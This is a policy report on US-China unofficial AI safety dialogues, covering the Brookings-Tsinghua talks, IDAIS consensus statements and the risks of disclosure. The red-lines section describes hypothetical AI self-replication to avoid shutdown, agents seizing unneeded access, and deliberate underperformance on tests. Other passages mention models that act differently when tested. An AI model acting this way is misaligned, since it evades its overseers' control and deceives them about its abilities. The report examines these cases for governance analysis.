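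The later entries deal with AI risk. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 such terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions are unusual. The one for "existential risk" requires only permanent harm to 20% of the world's population, while researchers usually reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

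Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its purpose went beyond agreeing on definitions. "It's about understanding why we define things differently," she said, according to the state-run China Daily. This is a realistic aim for scholars, but their understanding helps only if officials share it. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, points out in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that no mechanism brings the definitions into the US standards agency's work. He suggests appointing liaisons between the dialogues and both countries' standards bodies.

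### The 2026 report on non-state actors

In 2026 members of both delegations published a collection of essays on how the two countries could stop terrorists, criminals and other private groups from misusing AI. Kyle Chan, who opened the collection, made three proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

First, the two countries could agree on what AI models should refuse to help with, such as making biological weapons. If only one country's models refused, a terrorist could use the other's. Second, they could share information about people who had tried to misuse models, including examples of what those people typed. Third, they could set up emergency channels for cases in which a group disguises an attack to look as if it came from the other country.

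The last two proposals are harder to carry out than they look. The two governments disagree about who counts as a threat, and Washington would worry that Beijing might put political dissidents on its list. An emergency channel would need to carry evidence, such as records from the servers involved, because a government would call to deny an attack whether or not it had ordered it.

Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, the two Chinese authors, accepted Chan's account of the danger. Qi wanted to start with small steps, such as parallel safety practices for chemical and biological questions, and warned against broad restrictions that would hold back poorer countries. Zheng thought two countries could not solve the problem alone, because malicious users would turn to whichever country had the weakest rules. He wanted Washington and Beijing to take any agreement to the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon,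 an American participant, supported Chan's ideas but doubted that they would be enough while the major powers were using advanced technology against each other. He ended by urging China and Taiwan to find a political settlement within most readers' lifetimes, although the discussion of AI safety was meant to avoid such disputes.

The collection consists of signed opinions, and its contributors do not commit to a joint text. In March 2026 CISS published its own volume on the subject in Chinese, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. It contains six essays by Chinese authors, including versions of Qi's and Zheng's, but none by the Americans, so a Chinese official who relied on it would read the replies to Chan without Chan's essay.

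Non-state actors were a shrewd choice of subject for the dialogue. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), analysts at the Asia Society, a New York institution that promotes ties with Asia, judged that Chinese regulators care mainly about controlling information. They expected proposals about loss of control to make little headway in Beijing and thought those about cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. The dialogue had run into a related difference over artificial general intelligence. At the January 2025 event, Lu doubted that current methods would ever produce it, while Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided. By September 2026 she could point to two leading figures in Chinese AI companies, the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, who were discussing artificial general intelligence in public, so the difference may be narrowing.

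### Did the dialogue prepare the events of 2024?

Supporters credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping bring about the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 and the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons that November. The first step in assessing this claim is to check the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings and CISS hold their first round |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" in nuclear decisions |
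| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to start official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl publish their article on laying the groundwork for AI dialogue |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva |
| 30 August 2024 | Brookings publishes the American glossary |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for Geneva, but they do not explain how. Two presidents had ordered those talks, and their officials would have met with or without Brookings. The dialogue could still have improved the meeting by helping both governments agree on what to discuss. But in July 2026 Hass, who took part in the dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived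 with different expectations about the agenda (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026). After nearly five years of unofficial talks, the officials still lacked the basic preparation that such talks are supposed to provide.

The evidence that the dialogue contributed to the nuclear statement is stronger. Kahl said that the two delegations had found they both wanted humans to control nuclear launches, and that he was proud when the presidents endorsed the principle. Forrest went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions and Brookings published it only eleven weeks before the presidents met. Forrest had also paid for the project he was praising.

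Officials had their own reasons to want the statement. The Pentagon made its promise while Kahl was running its policy office, before he led the delegation. The idea may therefore have come from the US government and reached the Chinese participants through the dialogue. In early May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in China-US Focus that the statement was the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. No official is known to have traced the statement's wording to the dialogue.

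It is unclear whether the dialogue helped persuade Beijing. Chinese participants may have told officials that the American proposal was sincere and safe to accept, but if so, they probably did it privately. No known document shows their influence in the way that a Central Committee resolution did in 1986, when it adopted the seismologists' plan. The promise also required little of China, whose leaders have always kept tight control of their nuclear weapons. The dialogue may well have made the statement easier to reach, but Washington would have asked for it anyway and Beijing had little reason to refuse.

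The Chinese participants disagree about its value. Sun Chenghao of CISS wrote that it drew a clear red line, while Zheng called it "largely symbolic".

A later proposal may be a cleaner test. In June 2026 Sun suggested extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, with Track 2 meetings starting on the definitions. Five months later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Sun's proposal came first and is in writing, and no one can show the same for 2024. But Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention military decisions, though one would expect a CISS fellow's idea to appear first in Chinese government statements.

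### What the participants think they can do

Hass and Edelman made fairly modest claims for the dialogue. Edelman said the two countries kept talking out of mutual interest, because there was no trust to build on. People outside government can try out ideas while both governments keep "total deniability", and officials can ignore the results or borrow from them. He had worked in government and knew officials had no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". He did not think Track 2 could ever claim better access than official talks, but he hoped it could supply better ideas.

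Hass added that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. This is probably true of most negotiations, but it makes a dialogue hard to judge, because its organisers can claim after any unproductive meeting that a breakthrough is near. Funders could ask the organisers beforehand what a good year would produce.

Xiao put more emphasis on preparing for when governments are ready. At the 2025 event she said that scholars should do the research first because officials might not yet be able to discuss the subject directly. She thought the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited everything else. Her claim is a careful one, since a few dozen experts can build trust much more easily than two governments can.

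By September 2026, Xiao was more concerned with what she called an "expertise-authority gap". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she explained that companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments hold the power to act. She wanted regular channels between these institutions and governments. For dealings between the two governments, she thought it practical to start with named contacts in the relevant agencies, who could later become part of a fuller crisis system.

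The American and Chinese accounts complement each other. Edelman wants governments to be free to drop an idea, while Xiao wants a reliable way for ideas to reach them. A dialogue needs both, and the Brookings group has so far been better at preserving that freedom than at getting ideas to governments.

### A written consensus and an official guest list

The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, run a dialogue on the digital economy that ends with recommendations from both delegations. Eight Americans and 16 Chinese met in Beijing for its eighth round from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American side. Xiao also attended.

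The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is more specific than anything the Brookings group has published jointly. The participants wanted the two governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They proposed a dialogue among leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control over AI, protected from pressures on the wider relationship. They also thought the two countries could soon make their methods for testing models compatible, even if they never adopted the same standards.

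Compatible testing methods would be useful even if the two countries set different standards. Suppose China tests a model with 500 dangerous requests and allows it to answer 5% of them, while the United States uses another 500 and allows 2%. If the two lists differ, nobody can tell which country is stricter. If both use the same list, each government can keep its own limit and still understand the other's results.

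Because the recommendations are dated and in writing, outsiders can check what became of them. The participants called for official talks on AI safety, which began in September 2026. Many other people had also called for them, so the talks are weak evidence of the participants' influence. The proposal on data centres would be a better test because it is unusual, but neither government is known to have adopted it.

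The text also includes requests unrelated to safety, such as easier visas for Chinese scholars and permits for some restricted chips. Several participants on both sides came from industry, including an American technology trade association and China's semiconductor association, and their companies would gain from looser controls. A sceptical official could therefore dismiss the safety proposals as a way to make a trade agenda look better, though these interests don't make the recommendations wrong.

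Chinese government agencies take part in the Track 1.5 dialogue with the Asia Society. The dialogue met in Beijing for the third time on 25 August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The other participants came from Chinese local authorities and think tanks, and from American organisations including the Asia Society. The participants planned to discuss political trust, trade, and cooperation on AI and other technologies.

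An idea raised at the dialogue could reach a Chinese ministry the same afternoon. But CCTV's report describes what the participants were going to discuss, and includes no AI proposal that anyone could look for in later government policy. The official talks on AI began a month later, but the two presidents had already announced them in May, so the timing is not evidence that the dialogue led to them.

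### Are the Chinese participants free to speak?

The most common objection is that these conversations are unequal, because an American professor can criticise the White House while a Chinese one may be repeating instructions. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the Communist Party as collapsing the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies. It is about Chinese AI models, but the same reasoning would leave little room for an independent Chinese scholar. Li, who has worked at several Chinese institutes, accepts that Western researchers have practical reasons to wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own analysis.

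Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China. Chinese participants could therefore safely say less about their own military. The Chinese glossary takes its distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons directly from a government paper.

The Americans took their definition of autonomous weapons from a Pentagon directive, so quoting the government is by itself weak evidence that a participant lacks independence. The Chinese participants also disagree in public with one another and with the official line. Zheng wrote that the Geneva talks had produced nothing substantive. In September Xiao said that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the new talks and had left Washington to shape them. These criticisms are mild, and nobody in the published material questions China's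 claim to Taiwan or the party's control of the armed forces. But they show that the participants have some freedom on AI policy, the subject the Americans came to discuss.

The other reply is that closeness to the state is useful. Li argues that it gives Chinese institutes more direct influence on policy at home. American participants have the opposite problem, since the people who attend these dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan made a related point about official talks in October 2026, saying that approval from the top in China mattered.

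An American may not find out what a Chinese scholar privately believes. But she may learn more about what Beijing will tolerate from a cautious answer by someone close to the government than from a frank answer by someone who is not.

### Do the talks delay action?

The second objection is that a government can use dialogue to look responsible while it carries on as before. Critics can point out that in seven years the Brookings group has produced glossaries and essays, and that its contribution to one statement is disputed and cannot be verified. For more than two of those years, the governments held no official talks on AI. The deniability that Edelman values also lets a government ignore its experts' recommendations without consequence.

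Scepticism about Track 2 is familiar in both countries. Hass said that he had met it inside and outside government. A May 2026 podcast from Tsinghua's CISS, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, included several minutes of discussion about whether Track 2 was "merely talking". Edelman answers that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake and that the aim is to give governments ideas they would not otherwise have.

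That answers the charge that the talks are useless better than the charge that they delay government action. To show delay, critics would have to name a measure that a government postponed because of the talks, and there is no obvious candidate. China introduced rules on generative AI in 2023, and the Trump administration issued its order on AI security in June 2026, a month after agreeing to talk to Beijing. No arms-control treaty was ready to sign either. James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

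The danger would be greater if one country held back while it waited for the other to agree, because a government that meant to race would have a strong reason to prolong the talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event, favoured technical exchanges that improve safety without requiring either country to restrain itself in return. He gave the example of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. If a Chinese engineer explains a better way to detect this behaviour, an American company can use it right away, whatever the Chinese government intends.

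## Case reports from AI dialogues between scientists and companies

A technical exchange of the kind Sheehan described needs people who build and test AI models, but few of them attend the policy dialogues. Scientists started their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in October 2023. The founders were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At each meeting, the participants sign a statement addressed mainly to governments and AI developers.

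### Five meetings

| Meeting | Signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Register powerful models, audit developers, shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | At least 24 | Rule out five dangerous abilities or kinds of behaviour |
| Venice, September 2024 | More than 30 | Prepare for emergencies, make developers show that their systems are safe, fund ways to check their claims |
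| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Agree on red lines that others can verify, design systems to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders and others | Keep cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the organisers' website, lists the people who signed the statements from the first four meetings. Only four of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley Park worked in China. More than half of those who signed in Beijing did, including the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody working at OpenAI or Google signed any of the four statements.

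"Track 2" describes the later meetings only loosely, because some signatories were close to government. An official from Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the first statement in both languages. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy, which would be very hard if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third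 of their research and development budgets on safety. A paper by Bengio, Yao and others made the same request that month, so the figure did not originate in the dialogue.

The English version calls AI safety "a global public good", which implies that somebody has to pay for something everyone benefits from. The Chinese version calls it a common interest of the whole world, which is easier to agree to. The Venice statement, by contrast, used the standard Chinese term for a public good.

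### The Beijing red lines

The best-known statement came from the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines.

The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. A model that could copy its files to a rented server after its operators tried to switch it off would cross the line even if it had never done so. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves when instructed to. Pan signed the next IDAIS statement.

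Under the line on power seeking, an AI system should not take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's computers might cross it by giving itself access to the payroll system, which it does not need. The word "unduly" leaves plenty of room for argument, because an agent that trades shares is supposed to gain resources for its owner.

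The signatories wrote that no system should "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Testers would apply this rule by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. If 20% of those with the model and 5% of those without it produced a workable plan, testers would still have to decide whether the difference was substantial, because the signatories set no threshold. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that AI gave "substantial" help with planning virology experiments, but they did not say whether this broke the rule.

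No AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 at least came close to crossing this line. Whether they crossed it depends on how much damage they could have done, because the line covers ability as well as actual harm.

The red line on deception protects the other four. A system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross those lines or is likely to do so. For example, a model might deliberately fail a test of its hacking skills, and its developer might then release it, believing it was harmless. In Shanghai in 2025, the signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts."

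To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted developers to show through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross them. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a global standard. Washington and Beijing would probably see that as a disguised trade sanction, and neither has accepted foreign auditors for its AI industry.

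### How the requests changed

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), was more practical about enforcement. Its signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. To use made-up numbers, if a model that could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself counted as over the line, a regulator could set the warning at 40%. The developer of a model that reached 40% would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Models below 40% would need only limited testing.

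The Venice signatories also wanted each country to have an authority that could respond to AI accidents, and an international body to bring these authorities together. They asked for research on ways for one state to check another's claims, such as software records or features built into chips. Over four days in Shanghai the next year, participants focused on deception by AI systems and again called for an international body, this time to coordinate red lines that outsiders could verify.

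The London statement is much narrower. Its text appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They asked governments to protect hospitals, water systems and power grids, and to develop their own ability to test frontier models. They also proposed that governments and developers agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, with a legal agreement to make this binding.

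American and Chinese companies would have to take different steps to follow the statement. American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so they could check users' identities as the statement recommends. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall them. For such models, the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the data before training.

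The official Chinese translation also gets the stakes wrong. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The error is minor in a long document, but it would mislead an official in Beijing about the size of the danger.

The London statement omits model registration, the one-third spending target, red lines and a new international body. It mentions loss of control only as one of the risks that cyberattacks should warn us about. The scientists may have changed their emphasis because cyberattacks had become urgent, or because both governments would discuss misuse by non-state actors. Both reasons are sensible, but governments could adopt everything in the statement and still do little about the risk that prompted the first meeting.

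### Did the statements have any effect?

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by one of the organisers, reports that the officials were enthusiastic, though this may have been politeness towards famous foreign guests. According to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, participants also met officials and executives after the Shanghai discussions.

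Similar language has appeared in several places, but there is usually another explanation. The clearest case is a Chinese standard that warns companies about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The warning resembles the red lines, but the standards committee published it on 29 February 2024, ten days before the scientists met in Beijing. Researchers had been writing about these dangers for years, and both groups probably drew on that work. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the red lines, had also chaired the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, so ideas could have moved in either direction between the scientists and the government.

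Company commitments are no easier to trace to the dialogues. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised to define levels of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. One of them was Zhipu, whose head had signed the red lines. But Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023. The Venice signatories acknowledged that their framework built on such policies, so the companies' influence on the scientists is at least as clear as any influence in the other direction.

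The closest match to the dialogue statements is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings, much like the Beijing and Venice statements combined. The laboratory helped host the Shanghai dialogue that week, and Concordia's head signed the dialogue's statement. The dialogues could plausibly have influenced the framework, but people who worked on both may have brought the same ideas to each.

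Official Chinese statements are usually too general to show where their ideas came from. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued four months after the red lines, promises to ensure "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", but Chinese regulators had asked for "controllable" technology ten years earlier. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that fears AI could cause human extinction, includes a passage on ensuring that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". This resembles the Ditchley request for a way to shut systems down, but the idea could also have come from the emergency stops that engineers have long put on machines.

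The government action that most closely matches the scientists' requests is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Two years earlier, the Venice signatories had asked countries to report AI incidents and plan for emergencies together. Many others had made the same request, and the channel connects two governments rather than the wider group the scientists wanted. Their most distinctive request, that developers spend a third of their research money on safety, would have been the best test of influence, but no leading developer is known to have agreed to it.

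### Closed talks with companies

Western AI companies have also met Chinese experts without issuing a statement. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work in the Middle East, arranged the talks with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. A March 2024 news report reposted by Today in the Markets also mentions private meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts.

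ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the meetings were between Western companies and Chinese scholars. An OpenAI employee who heard a good idea for a safety test could propose it at work the next week, while a Tsinghua professor would first have to persuade a Chinese company. No proposals have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone did either. These talks may have been more useful than the IDAIS meetings, or they may have achieved nothing.

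In May 2026, Singapore organised a scientific exchange that included IDAIS founders and staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what they thought researchers should work on, including how to assess the risk of losing control of a system and how to build secure facilities for testing models. An American host might have found it difficult to invite Huawei, which has been subject to US export restrictions since 2019. Agreeing on research priorities also commits a company to less than agreeing to a red line, which may help explain the wide guest list.

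### Safety at the World AI Conference

The World AI Conference in Shanghai combines a trade fair with official meetings and expert forums, and puts foreign scientists in the same city as many Chinese officials and executives. At the 2025 conference, the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the latest IDAIS statement, talked privately with Chinese officials about AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Chinese scientist Zheng Nanning warned there that self-improving AI systems could escape control.

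Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI that April. He is not on the lists of IDAIS signatories. A Chinese leader who worries about loss of control may therefore have learned about it from a Chinese adviser, and the international dialogues may have added little.

Safety was more prominent in 2026. Xi Jinping gave the opening address, as Premier Li Qiang had the year before. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for AI to remain "always" under human control and warned that frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure. The London scientists had made infrastructure their first priority three months earlier, but by then the danger was widely known.

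A conference forum is a poor place to learn what a Chinese regulator really thinks. Speakers address a large audience that includes their superiors and the press, so most will keep to safe remarks. If the Asia Society analysts are right that Chinese regulators care mainly about controlling information, a forum's statement that AI must stay under human control could satisfy both the regulators and the IDAIS founders, for different reasons.

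A scientific consensus on safety also has to compete with government priorities that scientists do not share. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded a United Nations dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI.

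### Designing a dialogue

Guest and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, wrote their guide for organisers in 2023. They drew on published work about two earlier series of meetings and one conference, handbooks by people who run Track 2 talks, and their own reasoning. Much of their advice is informed judgement, because the handbooks mostly deal with violent conflict, often between groups within one country, and the three researchers said they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

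| Advice | What it mainly rests on | What IDAIS has done |
|---|---|---|
| Find funding that neither side sees as biased | Evidence from Pugwash | The organiser takes no money from AI companies' laboratories |
| Keep confidential who said what | Judgement | It publishes a joint statement but no record of the discussion |
| Meet somewhere neutral | Judgement | Two meetings in Britain, two in China, one in Italy |
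| Include people from third countries | Judgement | Canadians, Britons and Singaporeans have signed |
| Consider publishing a summary | Judgement | A signed statement each time |
| Balance regular participants and newcomers | Judgement | Seven people signed all of the first four statements; 11 of the 32 Shanghai signatories were new |

Under the usual confidentiality rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. A Chinese scientist can then admit that a domestic standard is weak without being named in the press. The rule also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Paul Berg, who organised a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made the scientists' recommendations more legitimate. This is one organiser's recollection, but it is a reason to doubt that secrecy is always better.

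Guest and colleagues were unsure whether organisers should keep participants' names from the public. They suggested naming only some participants, since secrecy protects people whose colleagues might think they were helping a rival, but publishing famous names gives a proposal weight. IDAIS publishes the names of its signatories, which probably helps it get press coverage but may put off people in sensitive jobs.

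The guide suggests Singapore or Switzerland as a neutral venue because both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. Inviting people from third countries, such as Canada and Singapore, may similarly make participants less inclined to treat every point as a win for one side, and may make critics at home less suspicious of the meeting. Nobody has compared similar dialogues with and without these participants. However, American and Chinese scientists have less time to talk to each other when 30 people want to speak.

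Regular participants can build trust and return to an argument, as some nuclear scientists did in the 1960s, while newcomers widen the circle of people who know each other. About a third of the Shanghai signatories were new, according to the published lists, which seems a reasonable mix. But the guide also recommends choosing people who will engage constructively, and such a group will agree more easily than the profession as a whole. An IDAIS statement is therefore good evidence that eminent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text, but weak evidence of what most AI researchers in either country think.

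Some of the advice conflicts. Guest and colleagues wanted participants to look for the truth together and avoid anything like a negotiation, but 30 people who must approve a common text before they leave are bound to negotiate over its wording. Guest and colleagues also advised against concentrating on military uses of AI, since national security tends to make people think in terms of winners and losers, but the Brookings-Tsinghua group chose that subject and continued for years.

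The IDAIS meetings follow much of the guide's advice because some of the same people were involved in both, so organisers should be careful about treating IDAIS as proof that the guide works. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, and he signed the first IDAIS statement on the day the guide came out.

### What a safety discussion might give away

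The main security objection is that talking about safety can help a rival build more powerful AI. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) divides this risk into two parts. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with military or other dangerous uses. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how advanced a country's systems are when its government wanted to keep that secret.

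Proliferation is a problem because many safety methods also make a model more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers helps it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but also makes it better at writing code, including code for a cyberattack. Research into how models work internally, which some scientists pursue for safety reasons, also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. A country that learned such a method from a dialogue might use it in weapons or to compete economically. If it caught up, both countries might cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and one more developer could cause an accident.

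Participants can disclose sensitive information without explaining a method. One may reveal what a company's unreleased model can do, either deliberately, because he thinks openness will build trust, or by accident while describing his laboratory's work. A rival who learned that the AI controlling a power grid was easy to fool would know where to attack, and one who learned that a feared military system did not work might take greater risks. Guest and Williams also noted that companies could keep their staff out of the dialogues for fear of leaks.

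It is less clear whether disclosure would speed up the race. In one mathematical model that Guest and Williams cite, the danger increases as rivals know more about each other's progress. In a later model, this was true only when a small lead greatly improved the chance of reaching the technology first. A government that overestimates its rival may slow down when it learns the truth, but one that discovers it is behind may speed up. Guest and Williams therefore thought national security was a stronger reason to keep capabilities secret than the risk of speeding up the race.

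Dialogue is dangerous only if it reveals something the other side does not already know. Researchers published the method of training on human ratings in 2017, so a Chinese engineer can learn it without a private meeting. University scientists discussing published work have little to leak. Company staff know far more secrets, but they are also the people who could put a safety idea into practice, so meetings like those in Geneva and Singapore carry more risk and more possible benefit.

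### Safer and riskier topics

Guest and Williams listed topics that participants could discuss with little chance of either kind of leak, and the safer examples below come from that list. Some of the riskier examples are also theirs, and the others follow from their reasoning.

| Subject | Safer | Riskier | What the riskier discussion could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company procedures | Who must approve a model's release | Unpublished test results behind a decision | How capable the model is |
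| Safety methods | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Unpublished ways to make a model follow instructions | A technique that also makes the model more useful |
| Testing | How to test whether a model can evade human oversight | Working attacks from a test of hacking skill | Methods that an attacker could copy |
| Accidents | General ways in which a disaster could happen | A known weakness in a system that runs a power grid | A target |
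| Policy | Lessons from national regulation, red lines | Areas of secret research that a company is funding | What it may soon be able to build |

Procedures are safer to share than results because two companies can compare who signs off on a release without describing the model. Sharing some procedures could even reduce proliferation, for instance if both companies learned to protect their models better against theft. The safety methods on the list improve safety without adding much to what a model can do. Stopping a model from seeking excessive influence is another example. Sheehan's suggestion of testing for models that behave differently when they recognise a test is also safer to share, because this behaviour is a way to evade oversight.

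People can move from a safe topic to a risky one with a single question. Suppose an American explains that her company delays a release when a model does too well on a hacking test. A Chinese participant naturally asks whether this has ever happened, and a truthful answer may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Guest and colleagues recommended agreeing beforehand not to share technical specifics and inviting people likely to respect the rule. Organisers could also ask each company to approve its staff's examples in advance, though this would make the discussion stiffer.

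The London requests would test these limits. If the two countries shared the software flaws their AI systems had found, they could fix the flaws sooner, but each would learn how good the other's systems were at finding them. They could instead compare how long companies give defenders to repair their software before releasing a model, which would reveal very little and might still protect a hospital.

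Guest and Williams considered only leaks from agenda topics. Their list offers no protection if someone copies a participant's laptop at the hotel or tries to recruit him over dinner. Organisers can reduce that danger by telling people to leave work devices at home, but security officials may still reasonably object to a meeting with a harmless agenda.

Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without exposing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A Chinese company might eventually use such a proof to show that it had run an agreed safety test on the model it later released. Dong acknowledges that this work is at an early stage. The proof would also be only as useful as the test. If both countries used a test that missed a dangerous ability, they could verify each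 other's results and still be wrong about the risk.

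## How political pressure limits unofficial contact

Organisers can choose a harmless agenda, but they cannot issue visas or protect participants' jobs. The US and Chinese governments both say they favour contact between their citizens, but since 2018 each has made some of that contact riskier in the name of national security. Few of these measures mention AI dialogues, but they affect the scientists, students and local officials who might take part.

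### Investigations of scientists in the United States

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage on Beijing's behalf. It prosecuted hackers and company employees. It also prosecuted university scientists, often for failing to tell a funding agency about ties to a Chinese institution. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, the department openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

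Prosecutors charged the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber and the MIT engineer Gang Chen over their ties to China, but accused neither of spying. In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen a month later, a year after charging him, after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose the ties.

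The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) saw little evidence that the illegal activity it uncovered had been worth the expense, and very little that trade secrets had reached China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, whose contributors were among the people under suspicion. The department kept a broader effort against several hostile governments, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to bring the initiative back, but the bill did not become law.

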